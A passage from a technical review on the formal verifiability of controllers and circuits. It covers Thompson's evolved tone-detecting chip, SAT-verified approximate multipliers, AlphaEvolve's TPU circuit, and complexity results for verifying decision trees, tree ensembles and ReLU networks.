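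Researchers who later reanalysed the circuit could not reproduce its behaviour in a digital simulation or by building it from separate chips. The circuit becomes inactive within a few tens of nanoseconds after its input goes high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Something on the chip must record the length, perhaps a slowly changing electric charge, but the researchers could not identify it. The unconnected cells seem to matter because they alter the delays of signals passing next to them.

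The logic diagram was still useful for showing that every high input resets the circuit's feedback loops to the same state, and measurements on the chip agreed. The circuit is therefore unlikely to change its behaviour suddenly after working correctly for a long time.

Temperature also affected the circuit, which had evolved with the chip at about 31 °C, give or take 5 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

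The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, and it also performed worse on another chip of the same type. But another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there. A proof about the best circuit would have to model a particular piece of silicon within a certain temperature range.

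Engineers avoid this problem by restricting their designs. They divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and often use a clock so that every gate settles before the next step begins. These restrictions make the logic diagram an accurate model of the chip. Thompson deliberately left them out to give evolution more freedom, and that choice, rather than evolution itself, makes his circuit hard to verify. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. Such tests could produce more robust circuits, but they would not prove the circuits correct.

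### Comparing candidates with a reference circuit

A search that keeps to the engineers' restrictions can check its candidates formally. In 2011, Vasicek and Sekanina applied formal verification to evolved circuits that had to compute exactly the same function as the original. Češka, Matyáš and colleagues applied it to approximate circuits in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (2020). These circuits save chip area and power by allowing small errors, which some applications, such as image processing and neural networks, can tolerate.

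The search uses Cartesian genetic programming and starts with an exact circuit, such as a multiplier. In each generation, it makes one altered copy of the best circuit so far. For a 16-bit multiplier, it changes at most eight gate functions or connections at a time. If the copy is larger than the best circuit, the search discards it without a check. Otherwise, a solver has to prove that

|G(x) − C(x)| ≤ T for every input x

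where G is the exact circuit, C is the candidate and T is the largest permitted error.

To do this, the program builds a *miter*, an auxiliary circuit that feeds the same input to G and C, subtracts one output from the other and compares the difference with T. Its single output bit is 1 if the difference is too large. The program translates the miter into a formula whose variables are true or false, and a SAT solver searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that makes the bit 1.

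For example, an exact multiplier for two numbers from 0 to 3 can be built from six AND gates and two XOR gates. A candidate with four ANDs and one OR gives the right product for 15 of the 16 input pairs, but outputs 7 instead of 9 for 3 × 3. With the gate sizes that Češka and colleagues use, the candidate takes half the area of the exact multiplier. If T is 2, the solver finds no violation and the search accepts the candidate. If T is 1, the solver returns 3 × 3 as a counterexample.

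Trying every input works for a circuit this small, but a 16-bit multiplier has about 4.3 billion input pairs, and a search typically evaluates hundreds of thousands of candidates. The proof also avoids the rounding problem of neural network verifiers, because the formula describes the circuit bit by bit, without real numbers.

### Solver effort as selection pressure

Češka and colleagues noticed that the solver needed less than a second for some approximate 16-bit multipliers and several minutes for others with a very similar structure. If a slow candidate becomes the parent, its descendants tend to be slow too, and the search almost stops.

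They therefore limit how often the solver may backtrack on any one variable. If the solver reaches this limit without a proof, the candidate gets the worst possible score, as it would for violating the error limit. This steers evolution towards circuits that are easy to verify, even though nobody has specified what makes a circuit easy to verify. The backtracking limit also rejects some good circuits, but every accepted circuit has a proof.

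The following table shows how the limit affects the size of an evolved multiplier and an evolved divider. Each figure is the median size over 50 runs, as a percentage of the exact circuit's size. The permitted error is 0.1% of the largest number the output can represent.

| Backtracks allowed per variable | 16-bit multiplier, 1 h | 16-bit multiplier, 6 h | 23-bit divider, 1 h | 23-bit divider, 6 h |
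|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| 2,000 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 34.6 | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| 20,000 | 86.2 | 38.5 | 65.1 | 61.4 |
| Adaptive | 36.7 | 33.5 | 68.4 | 62.8 |

For the multiplier, a strict limit is much better in the first hour because the search can try more candidates. For the divider, a strict limit rejects too many candidates, and the most generous limit gives the best results. The two exact circuits are almost the same size, with 1,525 gates in the multiplier and 1,512 in the divider. But the longest chain is 34 gates long in the multiplier and 455 in the divider, so gate count alone is a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to verify.

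The adaptive version starts with a low limit, raises it when improvements become rare and lowers it when they become frequent. Across the circuits and error limits tested, its results averaged about 6% larger than the best result for each task, compared with 14% for the best fixed limit.

### Sizes, error limits and savings

Earlier formal methods had not gone beyond 8- to 12-bit multipliers. In 2017, Češka's group reached 32 bits with a fixed limit on solver effort. The table below shows the 2020 results for two smaller multipliers after six hours with the adaptive limit, again as a percentage of the exact circuit's size. The exact 24-bit multiplier has 3,520 gates.

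| Largest permitted error | 16-bit multiplier | 24-bit multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| 0.01% | 54.0 | 26.3 |
| 0.1% | 33.5 | 16.0 |
| 1% | 15.9 | 7.4 |

These sizes are sums of gate areas, which Češka and colleagues consider a good estimate of chip area and power consumption. They also synthesised some of the 16-bit multipliers for a real chip technology. For the same error, these multipliers used less energy and time than the usual hand-designed approximations, such as multipliers that ignore the lowest bits.

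The error limits allow large relative errors in small products. A 16-bit multiplier has a 32-bit output, so 0.1% of the largest output is about 4.3 million. A circuit could output 0 for 2,000 × 2,000 and still satisfy the limit. This may be harmless where large products dominate the result, but it would be unacceptable in a controller that often multiplies small numbers.

### Keeping the candidates that time out

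A limit on solver effort can reject most of the useful candidates. In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolved multipliers with four accuracy settings that a device can switch between while running. They stopped the SAT solver after a fraction of a second and sent candidates that timed out to a separate group of processors instead of discarding them. These processors tested each candidate on every possible input while the search continued.

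For 8-bit multipliers with time limits between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, fewer than 1% of the solver's checks timed out, but 81–87% of the candidates that passed verification came from this group. The solver usually finds a violation quickly if there is one, so a candidate that times out is more likely than average to be correct. With the strictest limits and no exhaustive testing, the search verified no candidates and never improved on its starting circuit.

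Exhaustive testing is practical here because two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations. Qi and colleagues also used it for 16-bit multipliers, but two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, so a search for circuits of that size depends on the solver. They gave their method twice as many processors as the version without exhaustive testing, so the comparison does not show that their method is faster on the same hardware.

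Allowing only the smallest errors saved little. When the most accurate setting had to be exact, the evolved circuits were slightly larger than an ordinary multiplier because they also contained logic for switching between settings. A variant with permitted errors of 1%, 2.5%, 5.5% and 12% was 27% smaller. In its least accurate setting, the product of its area and power was 56% lower when it processed data from a real neural network.

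A proved error limit for a multiplier covers each multiplication separately, much as an input-output property of a controller covers a single decision. It does not show how well a neural network that uses the multiplier will perform. Qi and colleagues replaced the multipliers in several networks and briefly retrained them. A network that reads handwritten digits lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy with multiplier errors of up to 5.5%. A larger network that classifies photographs lost about 1.4 points with multiplier errors of up to 0.1%, though some of this loss may come from using 8-bit numbers.

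### AlphaEvolve's circuit

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes in place of random mutations. One change removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication that engineers had already optimised heavily, by rewriting part of its Verilog code (Verilog is a language for specifying chips). For example, if a circuit reserves 12 bits for a sum that never exceeds 1,000, two of them are unnecessary, since 10 are enough.

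Google integrated the change into an upcoming version of its TPU, a chip for running AI models. Google DeepMind says the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, but does not name the methods. A SAT solver can check such a change using the same miter as before with the permitted error set to zero, which requires the old and new circuits to agree on every input.

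Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. In it, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a proposed circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of chips. This may be the circuit from 2025. The announcement does not quantify the savings or describe a method of verification.

A counterintuitive circuit is not necessarily hard to verify, because the solver only compares its outputs with those of the original circuit. The 800 state machines that steered the grid robot had no original to compare with, so their proofs needed a human guess.

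## What made some controllers verifiable and others not

Whether a controller can be verified depends more on its form, its number of inputs and the property being checked than on its size or appearance, as the evolved circuits and state machines show.

### The cases side by side

| Controller | Origin | Inputs | Size | Property | Verdict | Cost | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
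| ACAS X table | Computed by dynamic programming | 7 | 648 billion combinations | Safeable advisory at each cut-point, if one exists | Violated at 32–899 million | 8 days on 480 cores | States between cut-points, sensor errors |
| ACAS Xu networks, one decision | Learned from a table | 5 | 45 networks of 300 ReLUs | Ten input-output properties | 6 hold, 2 violated, 2 with time-outs | 3.5–110 h per property, without time-outs | Aircraft motion, rounding |
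| ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs, closed loop | Learned from a table | 5 | 45 networks of 300 ReLUs | No near mid-air collision | Violated, but holds for a fast ownship | Usually under 1 min for a collision, 32 min for the proof | Sensor errors, manoeuvring intruders, motion between checks |
| ACAS Xu network with table fallback | Learned, plus table entries | 3, at fixed speeds | 304,000 boxes | Only advisories that the table gives for the same box | Holds by construction | 48–63 h per network design | Faults in the table, other speeds |
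| CartPole tree | Learned by imitation | 4 | 3 nodes | Pole stays up for ten steps | Holds | 1.5 s | Later steps, exact equations of motion |
| Pendulum formula | Evolved with its certificate | 2 | 2 constants | Reaches the goal safely | Holds | 4.5 min on average, with the search | Errors in the pendulum model |
| Grid-robot state machines | Evolved on tests | 5 yes/no inputs | A few states each | Reaches the target or correctly reports that it is unreachable | 231 proved, 569 undecided | 2 days on 32 cores | Hand-written model and theorems |
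| StarCraft fuzzy rules | Evolved in test battles | 10 | 150 rules | Four input-output requirements | 3 violated, then repaired by hand | – | The course of the battle |
| Lane-keeping network | Learned from human driving | 46,800 | 19 neurons, plus image layers | Neuron states stay bounded | Holds | Short proof by hand | Whether the car stays in its lane |
| Approximate 16-bit multiplier | Evolved with a SAT solver | 32 bits | A third of the exact circuit's area | Error of at most 0.1% of the largest output | Holds | 6 h, with the search | Effect on software that uses it |
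| Tone-detecting circuit | Evolved on a chip | 1 | 32 cells | None | No proof | – | The chip's physics |

The largest controller in the table is the one researchers could check state by state, while one of the smallest has no proof. The two rows for the bare ACAS Xu networks show how much the property being checked matters, because networks that passed most of the single-decision checks still caused collisions.

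### Tables, trees and decision diagrams

Checking an explicit table takes time proportional to its number of rows. The run over the ACAS X table checked about 2,000 combinations per second on each processor core. One more input with 20 cut-points would have lengthened the run from eight days to 160.

The time needed to verify a single decision tree is proportional to its number of nodes, as *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows for local robustness. A small tree is therefore easy to check, but some simple rules can't be written as a small tree. For example, the parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so a tree has to test all n bits on every path. It needs 2ⁿ leaves, as many as the truth table has rows, which is 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

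An ordered binary decision diagram is a more economical form. It tests the bits in the same order on every path, like a very regular decision tree, but paths merge wherever the remaining decisions are the same. For parity, the only thing that matters about the bits tested so far is whether they contain an even or an odd number of 1s. The diagram needs one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, which makes

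1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1

decision nodes, or 39 for 20 bits.

Checking such a diagram takes time proportional to its number of nodes. To find out whether the output can be 1 when the first three bits are 0, a program deletes the arrows for a 1 at those bits and follows the remaining arrows from the top. If it reaches the end point marked 1, that path is a counterexample to the claim that the output is always 0 for such inputs. This works because each path tests a bit at most once, so every path corresponds to a real input.

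A circuit for parity is smaller still: a chain of 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, computes the parity of 20 bits. But in a general circuit, one signal can feed many gates and the results can meet again later, so following paths no longer works. Deciding whether an arbitrary circuit can ever output 1 is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given input makes the circuit output 1, but no known algorithm always finds such an input in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The parity circuit is small and happens to be easy to analyse, but no fast check is known that works for circuits in general.

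Knowledge compilation means converting a rule into a form that makes certain questions easy to answer. Jia and Rinard did something similar when they ran a network on every point of a grid and checked the stored advisories. The converted form is usually larger, and its size can depend on small choices. Consider an alarm that sounds if any of 20 sensors is both switched on and triggered. A decision diagram that tests the two bits of each sensor together needs 40 nodes. If it tests all 20 switches before the triggers, it needs 2,097,150 nodes because it has to distinguish every combination of switches.

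Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the binary decision diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the bits. An ordinary multiplier circuit grows only with the square of that length. Češka and colleagues used circuits and a SAT solver to prove error limits for evolved multipliers of up to 32 bits. A function that is impractical to verify in one form may therefore still be verifiable in another.

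### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of several trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that deciding whether any input makes the sum positive is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into trees. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

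Each clause in a 3-SAT formula becomes one small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, the outputs sum to 13 if all the clauses are true, but to at most −13 + 12 = −1 if any is false. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can be positive could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The hard cases need many trees *and* many inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that, for K trees with up to n leaves each and d inputs, the time for an exact check grows at most like the smaller of

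nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ

For 50 trees with 100 leaves each and two inputs, the first expression is 10¹⁰⁰ and the second is 10⁸. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the second rises to 10²⁰, so a check with a polynomial bound can still be impractical.

Approximate methods scale better than exact ones. On an ensemble of 200 trees that reads handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues computed a guaranteed lower limit on robustness in 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. Training can also produce ensembles that are easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces a restricted class called large-spread ensembles, for which checking robustness takes time O(N + m log m), where m is the number of trees and N is the size of the ensemble, close to the linear time for a single tree.

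### ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, the basic question is whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) upheld the claim but repaired flaws in the proof.

One flaw was in the translation from 3-SAT. An input to a network can be any number, so the network needs a part that accepts only 0 and 1, for false and true. The original part also accepted values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

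relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else.

Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are active. Once these are specified, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm answers the question in polynomial time. A verifier could in principle try every combination, so the problem is polynomial for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and even if the property only limits each input and output separately. Another of their constructions shows that it is also hard when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

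These results are about finding a violation. Proving that none exists is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for showing that a problem has no solution. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, where the property is that the output never exceeds a given limit. The hardness result holds for any input range that contains at least a small solid region.

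The number of inputs and the number of layers both matter. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, start from the known fact that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n ReLUs has at most on the order of

n^(h·d)

regions. A verifier can examine them one by one, which takes polynomial time if h and d are fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly states that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

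### Why the ACAS Xu proofs succeeded anyway

NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network unless P = NP, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The networks in the hardness proofs encode logical puzzles, whereas the ACAS Xu networks were trained to copy a fairly regular table.

Having only five inputs partly explains why the network could be verified. With six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, the formula above gives an upper limit of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of ReLU states, but still too many for a verifier to examine one by one.

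The size of the region a property covers seems to matter more, as the contrast between properties 3 and 7 suggests. In a small box of inputs, many ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the network's ReLUs. Thirty ReLUs have at most about a billion combinations of active and inactive states, and a solver can rule out many of these at once.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks does not depend on exact coincidences between weights, since adding random noise to the weights does not remove it. By contrast, the simplex method, on which Reluplex is based, can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but a small random change to their numbers makes it fast on average.

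His proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, plus one spare. The largest output of this network is

(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of values leaves false. He uses formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth are always false. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 for the first kind and at most 180 for the second, so the verifier only has to decide whether the output can exceed 190.

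Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant. For 600 clauses, his bounds imply that this shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, which is less than the gap of 10. The noise almost never changes the right answer, so a verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would also solve the original problem. He concludes that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every network with noise added, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

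The irregular weights of a trained network are thus not enough to explain why verification works. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and no known theorem predicts which ones will be easy. For now, finding out whether a verifier can handle a particular network requires running the verifier on it.

### Networks with rounded arithmetic

A quantised network computes with numbers of a few bits, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proved that verifying the exact, bit-by-bit behaviour of such networks is PSPACE-hard, the same difficulty that Schilling and colleagues found for decision trees over a fixed number of steps. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026)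 shows that rounding makes verification harder only under particular conditions, although researchers often take the 2020 result to mean that it does so in general.

In the following table, a linear property compares weighted sums with constants, and a bit-level property can also refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

| What the verifier receives | Linear property | Bit-level property |
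|---|---|---|
| Network already rounded to its final format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network, and the number of bits for fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network, and the number of bits for general floating-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact level unknown |

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer properties, whereas Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to quantisation. According to the table, the jump requires both a bit-level property and a separately specified number of bits. That number can be very large even when it is short to write: 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but it would give a single input a million bits. Real controllers use 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on them.

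In practice, rounding can still make verification harder. With fixed-point numbers, the two straight pieces of a ReLU become a staircase with a huge number of steps, which Henzinger and colleagues explain makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Their improvements sped up an SMT-based method by up to three orders of magnitude. Rounding only the inputs, as Jia and Rinard did, makes verification easier if there are few inputs and the grid is coarse, because every combination can then be checked. Even five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

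### From one decision to a whole run

The results for networks and ensembles concern a single run of the controller. In a closed loop, the plant can be harder to handle than the controller. VESPA could not prove any CartPole tree safe for 200 steps, although the plant has only four state variables. A property that describes a sequence of events adds to the work, because the verifier has to combine the loop with an automaton that tracks which events have happened. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

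The proofs that cover unlimited time rely on a certificate, which is either a set of states that the system never leaves or a quantity that keeps falling. The proofs for the ACAS X advisories and HorizontalCAS use such a set. Those for the pendulum and the grid robot use a falling quantity, which is V for the pendulum and the distance at which each detour starts for the robot. A certificate can be difficult to find, but checking it only requires looking at one step or one detour at a time, instead of following trajectories indefinitely. If the certificate is itself a neural network, it needs its own proof, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

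### Whether evolved designs are harder to verify

Johnson argued that evolved programs are hard to check afterwards because people often cannot understand them. The tone-detecting circuit and the 569 undecided state machines seem to support this, but they differ from the successful cases in other ways besides their origin.

None of the complexity results depends on how a network or tree was produced, so its origin can matter only if a search tends to produce designs that are awkward to verify. Some evolved formulas are awkward, such as the hopping robot's sin(exp(s₈)), which swings through its full range when s₈ changes slightly. An engineer would probably not have written that formula, but excluding exponentials from the grammar would also have prevented it. The evolved pendulum controller is ordinary linear feedback, and its proof would be the same if an engineer had chosen the constants.

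The state machines are the best evidence that a missing explanation matters. All 800 have the same form and perform the same task, but the researchers proved only those that matched their guess about the method. The ACAS Xu networks and the ACAS X table also lack explanations, but Jeannin and colleagues could still check the table because they could derive a condition to check from the aircraft's motion. For the evolved multipliers, the exact circuit provided the condition. An explanation is most useful when neither the plant nor a reference design provides such a condition.

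Unmodelled physics is a better explanation than evolution for why the tone-detecting circuit lacks a proof. The multipliers also evolved, but as logic circuits, and they have proofs. Unmodelled physics can also affect hand-written controllers, since a proof about a braking rule fails on a wet road if the model leaves out wet roads. But a search that scores candidates on physical hardware is more likely to exploit such effects. It keeps any effect that raises the score, even if nobody understands it, while engineers usually avoid effects they don't understand.

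Whether the search included a verifier probably made the greatest difference. Manganaris and colleagues divide work on robot policies into methods that use a formal specification during learning and methods that verify the policy afterwards, and the same division applies to evolution. Češka and colleagues rejected any circuit that took the solver too long to check, so the surviving circuits were easy to verify. Wang and Zhu got a similar benefit without evolution by training programs on the verifier's bounds. Such results can make a method look better than it is, because a search that stops only when it finds a proof never returns an unproved design. Its failures are unfinished searches, such as seven of the ten runs on the boost converter.

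Engineered designs can also be hard to verify. A limit on solver effort that suited Češka and colleagues' multiplier rejected too many variants of their divider, although the exact divider has almost the same number of gates as the multiplier. Decision diagrams are impractical for verifying multipliers, whoever designed them. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they are harder to verify but behave the same, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from their structure.

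To isolate the effect of a controller's origin, researchers would have to engineer, train and evolve controllers of the same form and size for the same plant, then run the same verifier on each with the same time limit. Existing comparisons, such as Wang and Zhu's between programs and neural networks, do not meet all of these conditions.
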